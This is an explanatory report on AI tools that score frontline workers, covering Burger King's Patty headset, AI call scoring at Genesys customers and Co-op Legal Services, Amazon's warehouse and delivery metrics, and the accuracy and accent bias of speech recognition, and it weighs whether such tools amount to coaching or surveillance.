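# AI coaching tools that score frontline workers, and when coaching becomes surveillance

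## What AI coaching tools are and why they are called surveillance

An AI coaching tool is software that records people at work, assesses the recording with AI, and returns advice or ratings to the worker, the manager or both. Employers use these tools on frontline workers, who work in person or in live contact with customers, goods or vehicles, such as call agents, cooks, cashiers, warehouse pickers and drivers. The companies that sell and buy the tools tend to call them coaching, while critics call them surveillance. In 2026 the two sides had this argument over Patty, a headset assistant at the fast-food chain Burger King.

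### Burger King's Patty

Restaurant Brands International, which owns Burger King, presented Patty at an investor day in Miami on 26 February 2026. Patty is a synthetic voice in the headsets that restaurant staff wear. It runs on an OpenAI model and is part of a web and app platform called BK Assistant. According to Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI*, Burger King was then piloting the headsets in 500 of its roughly 6,600 US restaurants.

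Much of what Patty does is logistics. Staff can ask how to make a menu item, or report that an ingredient has run out so that the item comes off the digital menus. Patty also alerts the manager when the drink machine is low on Diet Coke or when a customer has used a QR code to report a messy bathroom (Durbin, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, Associated Press, 2026). Patrick Doyle, the parent company's executive chairman, told investors that replacing a drink flavour cartridge used to take more than a day and now takes an hour (Canadian Press, *Burger King to bring AI-based voice coach to Canada later this year*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Patty can also help staff sell extras.

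The controversy concerns what the software does with conversations, in which it detects courtesies such as "welcome to Burger King", "please" and "thank you". Thibault Roux, Burger King's chief digital officer, said the company had worked with franchisees and customers to decide what friendliness means in practice, according to Grocery Gazette's *Burger King cooks up controversial AI chatbot to monitor ‘friendliness’ in stores*, which does not mention workers taking part. Managers can ask the system about overall performance trends, which Engadget's *Burger King will use AI to monitor employee 'friendliness'* (2026), citing Roux's interview with The Verge, described as the friendliness performance of their location. The system starts listening when a car pulls into the drive-through and stops when the interaction ends, Deseret News (2026) reported.

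Burger King told the Associated Press that Patty is "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts." It said the aim was to help managers recognise their teams, and that the key words were one signal among many. In a statement quoted by Grocery Gazette, the company also said it had not designed the system to track or evaluate employees saying specific phrases. *Burger King Uses AI to Score “Friendliness” at the Drive-Thru* (Fisher, 2026) reports that the company gave the BBC a similar account, in which managers see only team-level figures and the system is not meant to record conversations.

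Several outlets reported it differently. Entrepreneur reported that Patty transcribes each conversation as it happens and gives every interaction a politeness score, which managers can see alongside speed of service and order accuracy. WBUR's *AI comes to the Burger King drive-thru* (2026) described headsets that give workers a "friendliness score". Fisher's own article uses the phrase "friendliness scores" a few paragraphs before the company's claim about team-level data.

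Both sides agree that the software picks out courtesies in drive-through speech and that some summary of them can reach managers. Burger King confirmed this to the Associated Press, and in an email to Restaurant Dive it listed "coaching insights" among the purposes of analysing drive-through audio. Doyle was blunter with investors, asking, "Are they being friendly? Are they saying welcome?"

It is less clear that the system scores named workers. Entrepreneur credits parts of its account to The Verge and a trade site, The Tech Buzz, and quotes no manager who has seen such a score and no worker who has received one. But Burger King's denials are weaker than they sound, because they mostly cover what the company intends and what it designed the system to do, and leave open what data the system keeps. A team figure is also built from individual workers' speech. If only one person takes orders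 on a shift, that shift's figure is theirs, and a manager can identify them from the staff rota.

The people who read the figures may not work for Burger King. Franchisees run more than 95% of the parent company's restaurants across all its brands, the Canadian Press reported. A head office statement about the tool's purpose does not show how a franchisee's shift manager will use it.

The software may also change, as Roux told The Verge that the company was "iterating" on detecting tone in conversations. In February 2026, the company described Patty as matching words, which is fairly simple. Judging whether a "thank you" sounded warm is much harder, and it could bring the tool under European rules on software that infers workers' emotions from their voices.

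How far Patty had spread by late 2026 is uncertain. The Canadian Press reported that the tool would be in every US restaurant by the end of the year, and in many of the chain's 380 Canadian ones at around the same time. But a spokesperson told Entrepreneur that every US restaurant would have access to the BK Assistant web and app platform by then, while the voice headset was in a pilot at 500. The difference matters to staff because the reports place the speech analysis in the headset. On 24 November, QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) named Burger King, Domino's and Papa Johns among chains using or testing such technology. Four days later, Wilkins (2026), in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons*, still described Patty in the present tense as monitoring drive-through staff for "please" and "thank you". Wilkins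 links that description to The Verge's original report, so it is poor evidence about the autumn. Neither article gives a number of restaurants, so the 500 in the February pilot remain the only firm count.

### What the software replaces

Supervisors coached frontline staff long before AI coaching tools existed. A call-centre supervisor would listen to a few of an agent's calls and go through them with the agent afterwards. A delivery supervisor might ride along for part of a shift, and a restaurant manager would stand within earshot.

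A handful of calls was weak evidence for judging an agent, since it could easily catch them on a bad afternoon. But the supervisor heard each call in full and usually knew something about the circumstances. Most of the working day also left no record.

Software changes how many calls employers review, as well as when they review them. Fisher notes that speech analytics is already common in call centres, and that businesses are moving quality checks closer to the moment of contact instead of reviewing calls afterwards. Call-scoring software, such as the kind Co-op Legal Services uses in Britain, marks recorded conversations against a list of criteria, and can cover far more calls than a supervisor has time to hear. This is an argument for the tools, because one bad call counts for less when an employer judges a worker on every call, but it also means the employer holds a record of every call.

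Researchers use the term "electronic performance monitoring" for using technology to observe, record and analyse how people do their jobs. A related term, "algorithmic management", covers software that does part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks or evaluating, rewarding and disciplining workers. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines it as the use of software, with or without AI, to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally carried out. Patty fits both terms because it monitors whether workers say "thank you" and talks new cooks through making a Whopper, which a shift manager used to do.

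### Why the word "coaching" settles little

In most of these disputes, the difference between coaching and surveillance depends on how a measurement is used. Its use is developmental if it serves only to help the worker improve, and evaluative if it is used to decide pay, ranking, discipline, promotion or dismissal.

The same measurement can be used for coaching or surveillance. Suppose a system reports that a cashier said "thank you" in 60% of drive-through orders last week. A manager might mention it in a quiet moment, suggest a habit that helps, and take no further action. A month later, the same manager might use that number to decide who gets the better shifts. A vendor's demonstration of the software would look the same whichever use the employer intended.

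If the employer collected the data for coaching, the second case is also called secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one given when it was collected. This can happen even if the employer collected the data in good faith. A manager who has to justify a difficult dismissal will look for evidence, and the coaching records are already there.

Some experts who commented on Patty drew the line in the same place. Stacey Cadigan, a partner at the advisory firm ISG, told Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Do you want some privacy with that?’* that an employer takes on a different level of risk once the data goes directly into a punitive or performance discussion. She also thought that new hires in particular could find live instruction extremely valuable, and that a chain with many sites could cut errors and make its service more consistent.

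Adam Seth Litwin, who teaches industrial and labour relations at Cornell University, was more doubtful. Litwin granted that the data could show a company where conversations stall and staff need support, but thought workers could easily experience such a system as "surveillance with better branding". Litwin proposed judging the system by whether Burger King would use Patty to compliment or reward people who do well. Without that, "the technology looks less like coaching and more like measurement".

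This is a sensible question, but it does not quite settle the matter. A bonus for high scorers also uses the scores to evaluate workers, and a worker who misses out may not feel coached. The question does help identify the one-sided arrangement that worried Litwin, in which the company gets better data and more control while workers carry the burden.

David Pullara, a business consultant who teaches marketing at York University in Toronto, raised an objection unrelated to surveillance. He told the Canadian Press that people can hardly focus on a customer with a second voice in their ear, and suggested using Patty for training when no customers are waiting. That would make Patty more plainly a coaching tool, but employers would lose the live prompts, which are a large part of its appeal to them.

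The label still has some value, because an employer that puts "coaching only" in writing has made a commitment that others can check. They can find out who sees the data, whether workers' names are attached, how long the company keeps it, and whether it has ever appeared in a disciplinary file. Until someone has checked, "coaching" is only a statement of intent. Employers elsewhere in the industry often don't claim that intent. QSR Web, summarising an investigation by the news outlet Capital & Main, reported that some fast-food systems produce individual scores and rankings that can influence scheduling, discipline and job security.

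### How common the tools are

The best cross-country figures come from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It covered 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. These include tracking location, setting targets, sanctioning poor work, keeping a performance leaderboard, and monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails. The shares below are from the OECD's policy brief on the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

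| Managers whose firms use software to… | United States | Four European countries (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| do at least one of the three | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

The OECD counts any software that does one of the 15 things, with or without AI, so these numbers are not adoption rates for AI coaching tools. A program that allocates shifts is enough to make a firm an adopter, and the OECD attributes the high totals to this broad definition. The answers also come from managers, and workers might describe the same firms differently.

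In the four European countries, 67% of managers report monitoring software and 35% report evaluation software, so at least about a third of firms there must use software to monitor workers but not to evaluate them. This only partly supports the claim that measurement can stay developmental, because a manager who reads the monitoring data and then writes a warning by hand is using it to evaluate workers without evaluation software. Across all six countries, 23% of managers report tools that reward good performance and 14% report tools that sanction poor performance. European firms are less likely to adopt tools that gather data from calls and emails, health information or location than tools that log working time or completed tasks.

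American firms show no such restraint. More than three-quarters of US managers said their firms provide ten or more of the 15 tools.

Managers who use the software mostly like it, and 60% said it improves their decisions. Yet nearly two-thirds reported at least one concern. The most common, reported by 28%, was that nobody is clearly accountable when a decision turns out wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. A worker with a complaint about a score would go to these managers. Nearly 90% of managers said their firms have at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or worker consultation, but the OECD says it needs more research to tell how well such measures work.

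### What someone judging a tool has to find out

People who choose these tools, negotiate over them or rule on them face much the same questions. It helps to take the questions in order, because an early mistake undermines the later answers. For instance, there is little point in asking whether feedback improves performance if the score behind it is wrong.

1. How does the software get from a voice, a movement or a vehicle's position to a score, and what does it drop on the way?
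2. Is the score accurate, and is it equally accurate for people with different accents, bodies, routes and customers?
3. Does the feedback make anyone better at the job, or only better at the score?
4. What does constant monitoring do to the people under it?
5. Who uses the score, and does it reach decisions on pay, shifts, discipline or dismissal, whatever the employer calls the tool?
6. What does the law allow? The answer in Europe and Britain differs a good deal from the answer in the United States, and within the United States it varies by state.
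7. What written rules would hold the employer to the coaching purpose, and who could enforce them?

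## Tracing how speech and movement become a score

To produce the score a manager sees, software converts sound or movement into text or events, compares these with a set of criteria, and adds up the results. Each step loses some information, and several use numbers that someone at the employer or the vendor chose, such as the weight given to each criterion. A worker who disputes a score needs to know which step went wrong, because a misheard word requires a different remedy from a badly chosen weight.

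Call centres have the best-documented version of this chain. Christl (2023), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, studied the software for Cracked Labs, a research institute in Vienna, by reading several thousand pages of vendors' documentation. Most of it came from Genesys, a US company that reported 4,000 customers using its cloud system to manage 720,000 workers. Christl acknowledges that documentation is better evidence of which features employers can switch on than of which ones they do.

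### From a conversation to a transcript

Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report that 81.3% of survey respondents in British telecoms and finance call centres were constantly recorded, typically with sentiment analysis. Sentiment analysis software labels speech or text as positive, negative or neutral.

Genesys software can record an agent's screen as well as their voice. The company markets the same recordings for legal disputes, staff training and monitoring. In 2021 its website advised customers to keep every recording for compliance and added that this made productivity easy to monitor, which encourages secondary use. Christl notes that the passage has since disappeared.

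The employer also decides when recording starts and stops, so the score does not reflect events outside that window, such as a broken till or a colleague who needed help a moment earlier.

Speech recognition then turns the audio into text. The software outputs the words that best fit the sound, so a misheard word usually comes out as a plausible one. Readers can't tell which words are uncertain unless the vendor stores a confidence score for each one. Background noise, product names, accents and regional dialects all cause errors. Mistakes in small words can be the most serious. For example, if the software misses the faint "t" in "I can't waive the fee," a manager reading the transcript would think the agent had made a false promise.

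Next the software has to work out who said what. Many telephone systems store the agent and the customer on separate channels, which makes this easy. A single microphone in a shop or restaurant picks up everyone, so the software has to sort the voices by sound, which engineers call diarisation. If this fails, a customer's swearing can end up in the worker's record.

### Three ways to mark a transcript

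Once the transcript is labelled, the software can score it. The oldest method is keyword matching, which Genesys calls keyword spotting. An employer lists words and phrases, and the software reports whether they occurred. The list might include the approved greeting and closing, or phrases managers dislike, such as "calm down" and "I just work here". The method gives the same result every time, and a worker can verify it by reading the transcript. But it ignores meaning. "Thank you for nothing" would match "thank you", and an agent who calms a furious caller without using a listed phrase gets no credit.

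Vendors can build sentiment analysis the same way, by assigning points to phrases. In the Genesys documentation, "perfect" and "great" can receive positive points, while "ridiculous" and "unfair" can receive negative ones. Christl reproduces a report on a call lasting 3 minutes and 24 seconds. The customer's words totaled -30 and the agent's +27, so the call scored -3.

Christl takes these figures to suggest that the agent partly appeased an unhappy customer. But the figures would be the same if the agent had kept saying "great" to someone with a real grievance. The combined score also includes the customer's anger, which may have begun before the agent picked up. Genesys warns that some of its example keywords are too short or simplistic to use.

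A trained classifier works from examples instead of a list. The employer or vendor collects, say, 5,000 stretches of conversation, and people label each one as a good or poor apology. Training adjusts the model until its output matches those labels as often as possible. The model then estimates the probability that a new stretch is a good apology, and somebody has to pick a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, an apology rated 0.69 counts as poor.

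A classifier can recognise an apology in words that nobody thought to list. It can learn from sound as well as text, so it can pick up differences in tone. However, it can only reproduce the judgement of the people who labelled its training examples, so if they preferred brisk agents, brisk agents will score well. Its scores usually come without reasons, so workers have little basis for challenging them.

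The newest method gives a language model the transcript and a rubric, a list of criteria written in ordinary sentences, such as "The agent explained the next step and checked that the customer understood it." The model returns a pass or a fail, often with a short reason and a quotation from the call. It handles paraphrase and context well, and can judge whether an explanation answered the customer's question. An employer can change a criterion by rewriting a sentence, without relabeling thousands of examples.

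That convenience also lets the employer change the standard overnight without telling anyone. The meaning of a vague criterion such as "was professional" depends on the model. The same transcript can get different marks on different runs, and a vendor's update to the underlying model can shift everybody's scores at once. The stated reason helps a worker check the mark against the transcript, but it may not describe how the model arrived at the mark.

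| Method | What people supply | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | A list of phrases, sometimes with points | Whether someone said the words | Paraphrase, sarcasm, whether the words helped |
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples and a cut-off | Speech that resembles the examples, even in new wording | Qualities that nobody labelled |
| Language model with a rubric | Written criteria | Whether the conversation meets a criterion in context | Tone, if it receives only text, and the intended meaning of a vague criterion |

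None of the three methods detects facts missing from the recording. If an agent gives a wrong answer because the customer database was wrong, the transcript will look the same as if the agent had been careless.

Christl found that some vendors claim to rate friendliness or empathy from tone of voice as well as words. This can amount to emotion recognition, in which software infers emotions from a person's voice, face or body. European law defines it separately from sentiment analysis of text, so a buyer needs to know whether the tool analyses the audio or only the transcript.

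### A worked call score

After marking, the software combines the passes and fails into one number. Vendors rarely publish their formulas, so this example is illustrative. In it, an employer has chosen five criteria with weights that add up to 100.

| Criterion | Weight | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealt with the customer's problem | 30 | Met | 30 |
| Checked the customer's identity | 25 | Met | 25 |
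| Explained the charges | 20 | Missed | 0 |
| Responded to the customer's worries | 15 | Met | 15 |
| Closed the call as scripted | 10 | Met | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 |

The AI supplied only the "Result" column. Managers chose the criteria and weights or accepted the vendor's. If they had given the scripted closing 20 points and the explanation of charges 10, the same call would have scored 90 and, with a pass mark of 85, passed instead of failing.

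The formula also needs a rule for criteria that do not apply. Suppose this customer had no charges for the agent to explain, and the agent skipped the scripted closing. If the software counts the charges criterion as missed, the call scores 70. If it counts the criterion as met, the call scores 90. If it drops the criterion and rescales the rest, the agent has 70 of 80 possible points, for a score of 87.5. The first rule may not be defensible, but the other two can be defended, and a worker who sees only the total cannot tell which of the three the employer uses.

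Averaging over many calls reduces the effect of an unlucky one, since one call at 80 and nineteen at 100 average 99. But averages can mislead when agents handle different mixes of calls. In another illustrative example, Agent A averages 95 on billing questions and 80 on complaints, while Agent B averages 93 and 78. A does better on both, but four-fifths of A's calls are complaints, against one-fifth of B's, so A's overall average is 83 and B's is 90. A manager who ranks them by overall average will send A for coaching, even though A is the better agent. Comparing complaint calls only with other complaint calls would avoid this, but the employer decides whether to do that.

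Software may also decide which agent gets which calls. Genesys sells predictive routing, which uses agents' past records to estimate which available agent will do best on each incoming call. The employer picks the measure, such as average handling time, the average time an agent spends on a customer contact, including time on hold. An agent's past figures can therefore affect which calls they get, and so their later figures.

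### Dashboards and live prompts

The result can go to a manager's dashboard or to the worker during the call. Genesys dashboards list agents by name, and a supervisor can rank them by sorting a column. Even the team figures come from detailed records of individual agents. Many columns require only a clock, not AI, such as time logged in, time on breaks, calls shorter than ten seconds, and calls that the agent ended before the customer did. Agents supply some entries themselves, by picking a reason code when they are unavailable and, in some cases, an outcome code after each call. A dashboard can therefore look precise while mixing measured times with AI judgements and hurried menu choices.

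The better dashboards let a supervisor check the evidence behind a score. Genesys shows which moments in a recording earned positive or negative points, and the supervisor can listen to them and add comments. Human review depends on this kind of access, because the reviewer needs the information as well as the authority to check and change what the software decided. If an employer deletes the audio but keeps the score, a reviewer can no longer correct it.

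Some vendors sell software that uses the same kind of marking during a call to prompt agents on how to speak. The software has only part of the call to work from, so it may prompt an agent to show empathy while the customer is silently looking for a card. Live prompts can be the most useful form of coaching because the worker can still put things right. They may also create a record of how often the worker ignored the advice, which an employer could count too.

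### Co-op Legal Services

A British case involved most of these steps. The Guardian reported on 8 October 2026 that Co-op Legal Services, part of the Co-op grocery and funerals group, was using AI to record and score calls with customers who wanted advice on wills, probate and estates. Its source, a whistleblower, called the system "oppressive and dystopian". Rose (2026), in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, set out the allegations and the company's reply four days later.

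According to that account, the system comes from OpenAI and assesses more than 50 aspects of every call. It produces a percentage score and pass and fail results, and managers use this data to analyse employees' performance. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), also drawing on the Guardian, adds that the company had introduced the monitoring in the previous couple of months and that it covered dozens of staff. They can be monitored for several hours a day, depending on how long they spend on the phone.

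An employee who spoke anonymously to the Guardian contrasted this with the occasional compliance check, saying the AI now monitored "absolutely every word that you say" and calling it the thin end of the wedge. The employee objected to constant assessment, which greater accuracy would not change.

Co-op Legal Services rejected the description. It said AI was more efficient than traditional methods and let the company review all customer conversations, keep standards consistent and give colleagues better-informed coaching. It called the technology a key part of quality assurance and a support tool that does not make the decisions. It was confident that the system met the requirements of the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. Caoilionn Hurley, managing director of Co-op Life Services, said human judgement and accountability remained central to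 every client relationship.

A law firm has better reasons than most employers to check every call. Bad advice about an estate can cost a family a great deal, and a grieving customer may not notice that the advice was bad. Checking every call could also protect agents from unfair complaints.

Rose reports that the company had received no formal complaints or grievances and that staff had not criticized the system in a recent survey. This is weak reassurance because the system was only a couple of months old, Rose does not date the survey, and at least one employee chose to speak to a newspaper anonymously.

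The company's public statements list none of the 50-odd criteria and give no weights. The description fits a language model marking calls against a rubric, though Rose writes that the system "has been trained" to assess them, which could also mean a classifier. Either way, the percentage is hard to interpret. If there were exactly 50 criteria of equal weight, each miss would take off two points, and ten misses would give 80% whether they were slips in phrasing or omissions that left a customer badly advised.

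The weights matter more because the company also uses the data to find ways of improving sales, the Guardian reported. Empathy and selling can conflict when the caller is recently bereaved. An agent who holds off on mentioning another service may gain on one criterion and lose on another, and the company's weights determine which counts for more. Co-op's statements don't make clear whether repeated fails can count against someone in an appraisal.

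### Scanner rates and idle time at Amazon

Warehouse work is easier to turn into numbers because much of it already involves scanning. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers through online communities and 16 interviews. They describe buildings where every item, shelf, container and staff badge has a barcode. Workers log in by scanning their badges, which links each later scan to a name as well as a time and place.

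From those records the software calculates a productivity score, a number that sums up a worker's speed or output over a period, using little more than subtraction and division. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) described three such measures, using Amazon documents, letters from Amazon's lawyers and interviews with workers.

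The "rate" is the number of tasks a worker completes in an hour. Workers told the Committee that expected rates were as high as 350 items an hour for stowing and 450 for picking. Those who load small packages into a heat-sealing machine reported 600, or one every six seconds.

"Takt time" is the average gap between one scan and the next. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less across a whole shift, with no allowance for stretching, using the toilet or waiting for a faulty machine. At that pace, a ten-minute fault uses up the time for 46 scans. Another worker, near St Louis, had a card allowing 37 seconds to pack an order, whether it held one item or thirty.

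Amazon also measures inactivity. In 2020 it told members of Congress that "time off task" began once five minutes of unplanned time had passed between scans. In letters to the Committee in 2024, it said "unknown idle time" builds up when a worker is logged on but inactive, or has been logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason, and becomes time off task once it passes an hour in a shift. Twenty minutes away from a workstation could therefore count as time off task under the old definition but not the new one. The older rule probably explains why workers told Cheon and Erickson in interviews that they had to account for gaps of only a few minutes. The researchers followed these workers' online communities between 2020 and 2022.

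Managers then decide what a gap meant. In one case from December 2023, the system had logged 48 minutes of unknown idle time, which the worker attributed to several trips to the toilet. The manager exempted 14 minutes, including the walk to and from the toilet across a million-square-foot warehouse, and the remaining 34 minutes led to a written warning. Under the definitions Amazon later gave the Committee, 34 minutes is well short of "time off task", so the warning rested on idle time alone. A French ruling on Amazon dealt with similar idle-time measures.

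Scans don't record some work. The workers in Cheon and Erickson's study called restocking stations and clearing empty containers "indirect" labour, which somebody has to log by hand. One who trained colleagues had to enter a code, or the system would record no activity. Another said that when a conveyor stopped, the missed targets went on the worker's record. Managers can clear such entries, and two interviewees said it helped to be on good terms with them. Another said managers also edited workers' hours to improve the managers' own figures.

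The scan is also only a proxy for the work. One worker with ten copies of the same book would scan a copy and then the shelf, ten times over, before putting them all away at once. This shortened the average gap between scans, so the worker appeared to be stowing very quickly. The books reached the shelf, and this may even have been a sensible way to do the job, but the average no longer measured the work accurately.

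Amazon's lawyers told the Committee that the company compares each eligible worker's performance in a week with that of others doing the same work at the same site, and that the slowest 5% may face discipline. In a group of 60 that is three people, however fast the group works. A company document from 2020 added the condition that the worker's rate also be half the expected rate or less, which would spare most of them. The Committee did not know whether that condition still applied.

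Amazon called the Committee's report selective and factually wrong, and pointed out that Committee staff had interviewed 135 people out of more than 800,000 US employees. It said it bases its expectations on what a site's team achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season, so it asks only for what the vast majority show is possible. This reasonably answers the charge that the targets are arbitrary, but it also means that the standard can rise when the team speeds up, and that one worker's extra effort can make a colleague's ordinary pace look slow.

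Amazon managers use the word "coaching" here too. One low-level manager told the Committee that the company asks managers to identify "bottom performers" and coach them. The auditing software prompts the manager to ask for the worker's rate and takt time from the last shift, then to enter the current rate. One audit includes a question about whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen. Workers said the advice that followed was about speed, although some of it, such as packing tips, also covered how to do the job.

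### Cameras and telematics in vehicles

Delivery drivers work alone, so an employer that wants to assess their driving needs equipment in the vehicle. In *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, an opinion piece on the drivers' side, Rosenblum (2026) describes how Amazon's quarter of a million US delivery drivers log in to a phone app by facial recognition. The app sets their route and the order of deliveries. A windscreen camera called Driver•i, made by Netradyne, then monitors them in the cab.

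Footage is scored much like speech. Software locates the face, hands or seat belt and classifies each moment, for instance as eyes on the road or eyes elsewhere. Someone then has to choose how long a lapse must last before it counts as an event. Checking a mirror and reading a message can look alike for a second, so a one-second limit would flag many mirror checks, while a three-second limit would miss many messages. Vendors can tune the software to reduce such errors, but the employer will still get some of both kinds.

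Telematics records a vehicle's position and movement, using a phone or a fitted device, to assess driving. Restaurants that deliver can buy it from vendors such as Drivosity. A simple score, again illustrative, might start each trip at 100 and subtract 5 for each hard brake and 3 for each sharp corner. A trip with two of each loses 16 points and scores 84. With one fewer hard brake, it scores 89.

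Those five points depend on how the employer or vendor defines a hard brake. Suppose the device counts any loss of more than 7 miles per hour within one second, and the driver's two brakes measured 7.5 and 10. If the vendor raises the threshold to 8, the first brake no longer counts and the same trip scores 89. The device has no information about why the driver braked, so stopping for a child lowers the score as much as stopping late for a red light.

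The size of each deduction is also a choice. Taking off 5 points for a hard brake and 3 for a sharp corner implies that braking is the worse sign, which a vendor could support by matching events to crash records. Without such evidence, the weights are a matter of opinion. The score also depends on how the software defines a trip. A single trip with four hard brakes and no sharp corners scores 80. If the software logs the same driving as two trips with two hard brakes each, both trips score 90, and the average is 90. The formula also ignores distance, which favours short suburban runs over long ones through city traffic, unless the employer divides events by miles or compares drivers on similar routes.

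A driver's location alone can count against them. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, quotes a union representative at a large delivery company whose colleagues carry devices with GPS trackers. If they stop for one minute, a yellow dot appears on a map and the system reports it to a manager. The representative notes that a driver may have stopped to talk to a customer. Accurate location data can still lead a manager to the wrong conclusion, and the one-minute limit makes that more likely because ordinary deliveries involve stops of that length.

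### Cameras in kitchens

A camera above a kitchen line can assess the food or the people making it. Software might check whether a pizza has the right toppings, or time an order from the screen to the counter. Judging only the food can still be intrusive, because the staff rota can link a pizza to the cook who made it, as it can with Patty's team figures.

It is harder to tell who did what in a kitchen than in a van, because several people handle the same order and move in and out of the picture. The problem resembles separating speakers on one microphone. An employer can identify cooks by face, assign each camera zone to whoever should be standing there, or score the team as a whole. If it scores by zone, a slow grill adds to the burger assembler's recorded time, and a worker who leaves their station to help a colleague loses marks. An employer that wants only to improve the food can keep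 the results at team level without identifying faces.

### What to ask a vendor for

The buyer should put these requests in writing before signing, and a worker representative can make the same requests of the employer.

- One real worker's complete record for a week, with that worker's consent, including the recordings, transcripts or events, every mark and the final score. Someone should then recalculate the score by hand.
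- The full list of criteria in their exact wording, with the keyword lists or rubric, and the names of the people who can change them.
- For a classifier, the instructions given to the people who labelled the examples, and the cut-off for each label.
- The weights, the pass mark, the rule for criteria that do not apply, and any single failure that sinks the whole score.
- For movement, the definition of every event, such as the length of a stop or the force of a hard brake, and the evidence behind each threshold.
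- The averaging period, the minimum number of calls or trips behind a published score, and the group that the software compares each worker with.
- The settings the product arrives with. Christl warns that vendors' defaults and recommendations can influence how employers use these systems, so the buyer should know which ones it has accepted without discussion.
- Everything the tool stores about a named person, including ignored prompts, and who can see it.
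- A log of corrections showing who changed a mark and why, and whether the change carried through to averages that managers had already seen.
- Advance notice of any change to the model or formula, with old calls or trips marked again so that staff can see how far their scores would move.
- Permission to test the tool with the buyer's own material, if the vendor keeps the formula secret. The buyer can submit the same call twice with one sentence changed, or the same trip with one hard brake removed, and see what happens to the score.

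## Checking whether a score is accurate and fair

An employer can know exactly how its software produces a score without knowing whether the score is right. Vendors often defend their scores by pointing out that the software scores every call, while a supervisor would have scored only a few. Scoring every call does fix one serious problem with the old method, its small samples, but it leaves several others unsolved and makes one of them worse.

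### The case for scoring everything

Human reviewers typically audit fewer than 5% of a contact centre's interactions, according to Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. With so few interactions reviewed, a worker's score depends heavily on which ones happen to be chosen.

If a supervisor picks a few of an agent's calls at random, their average score will differ from the agent's true average. The typical size of that difference, the standard error, is the standard deviation of the agent's call scores divided by the square root of the number of calls picked. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 points, so about two-thirds of calls score within 15 points of the true average. The standard error is then 15 ÷ √3, or about 8.7 points, for 3 calls and about 1.1 points for 200 calls.

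About one in six three-call reviews will come out more than 8.7 points too low through bad luck alone, which is enough to make a good agent look like a poor one. Over 200 calls, luck will rarely move the average by more than two or three points. This greater precision benefits workers as well as managers.

The formula assumes that the calls are independent. If a billing system fails for a week and every caller is angry, the same problem affects the scores on 200 calls from that week, and the uncertainty in the average is greater than 1.1 points.

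### What volume cannot fix

Suppose the software marks each call against 50 criteria and gets each mark right 95% of the time. A call will then contain 2.5 wrong marks on average. If the errors are independent, about 8% of calls (0.95⁵⁰) will contain no wrong marks.

When these errors fall at random, scoring many calls evens out the fluctuations, but the errors still pull average scores toward 50. An agent who meets every criterion can only lose marks to errors and will average 95, while one who meets half of them gains as many marks as they lose and stays at 50. An agent who truly earns 86 will average 82.4 and fail a pass mark of 85, however many calls the software scores. The ranking of agents stays the same, though, because the error rate is the same for everyone.

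Averaging more calls does not cancel a constant error against one group. Suppose the software wrongly fails agents with a particular accent on two extra criteria per call, which lowers their scores by 4 points. If an employer compares two equally good agents, one of whom has that accent, using averages of 3 calls each, the agent with the accent will come out lower about 63% of the time, close to the 50% expected without bias. With 200 calls each, it will happen more than 99% of the time. Scoring every call averages out the random variation that used to hide the bias, and the result looks precise.

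### How often speech recognition mishears people

Engineers measure the accuracy of transcripts by word error rate. They count the words that the software got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words the person spoke.

In 2020 Stanford researchers tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to a passage reproduced in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it.

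The software has improved since, but the gap remains. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial systems on speech from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. Average error rates were 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. Error rates also varied widely by vendor, ranging across the four groups from 7% to 13% for Amazon's system and from 14% to 24% for Apple's.

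In the most relevant test for call centres, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, 2026) recorded 129 hours of role-played service calls in 14 English accents and ran them through 12 freely available speech recognisers. The table shows some of the error rates.

| Accent | Average of 12 systems | Most accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% |
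| African American | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% |

The most accurate system makes fewer mistakes with every accent, but its error rate for Scottish speakers is still more than twice its rate for general American ones. An update can also reduce errors for one accent and increase them for others. Between versions 2 and 3 of OpenAI's Whisper Large, the error rate for Indian English fell from 33.0% to 11.9%, while the rate for British English rose from 14.2% to 16.6% and for South African English from 16.2% to 19.1%. These figures are rough because each accent had only 10 to 16 speakers. Most of them spoke from quiet homes, and speech on a busy call floor is unlikely to be easier to transcribe.

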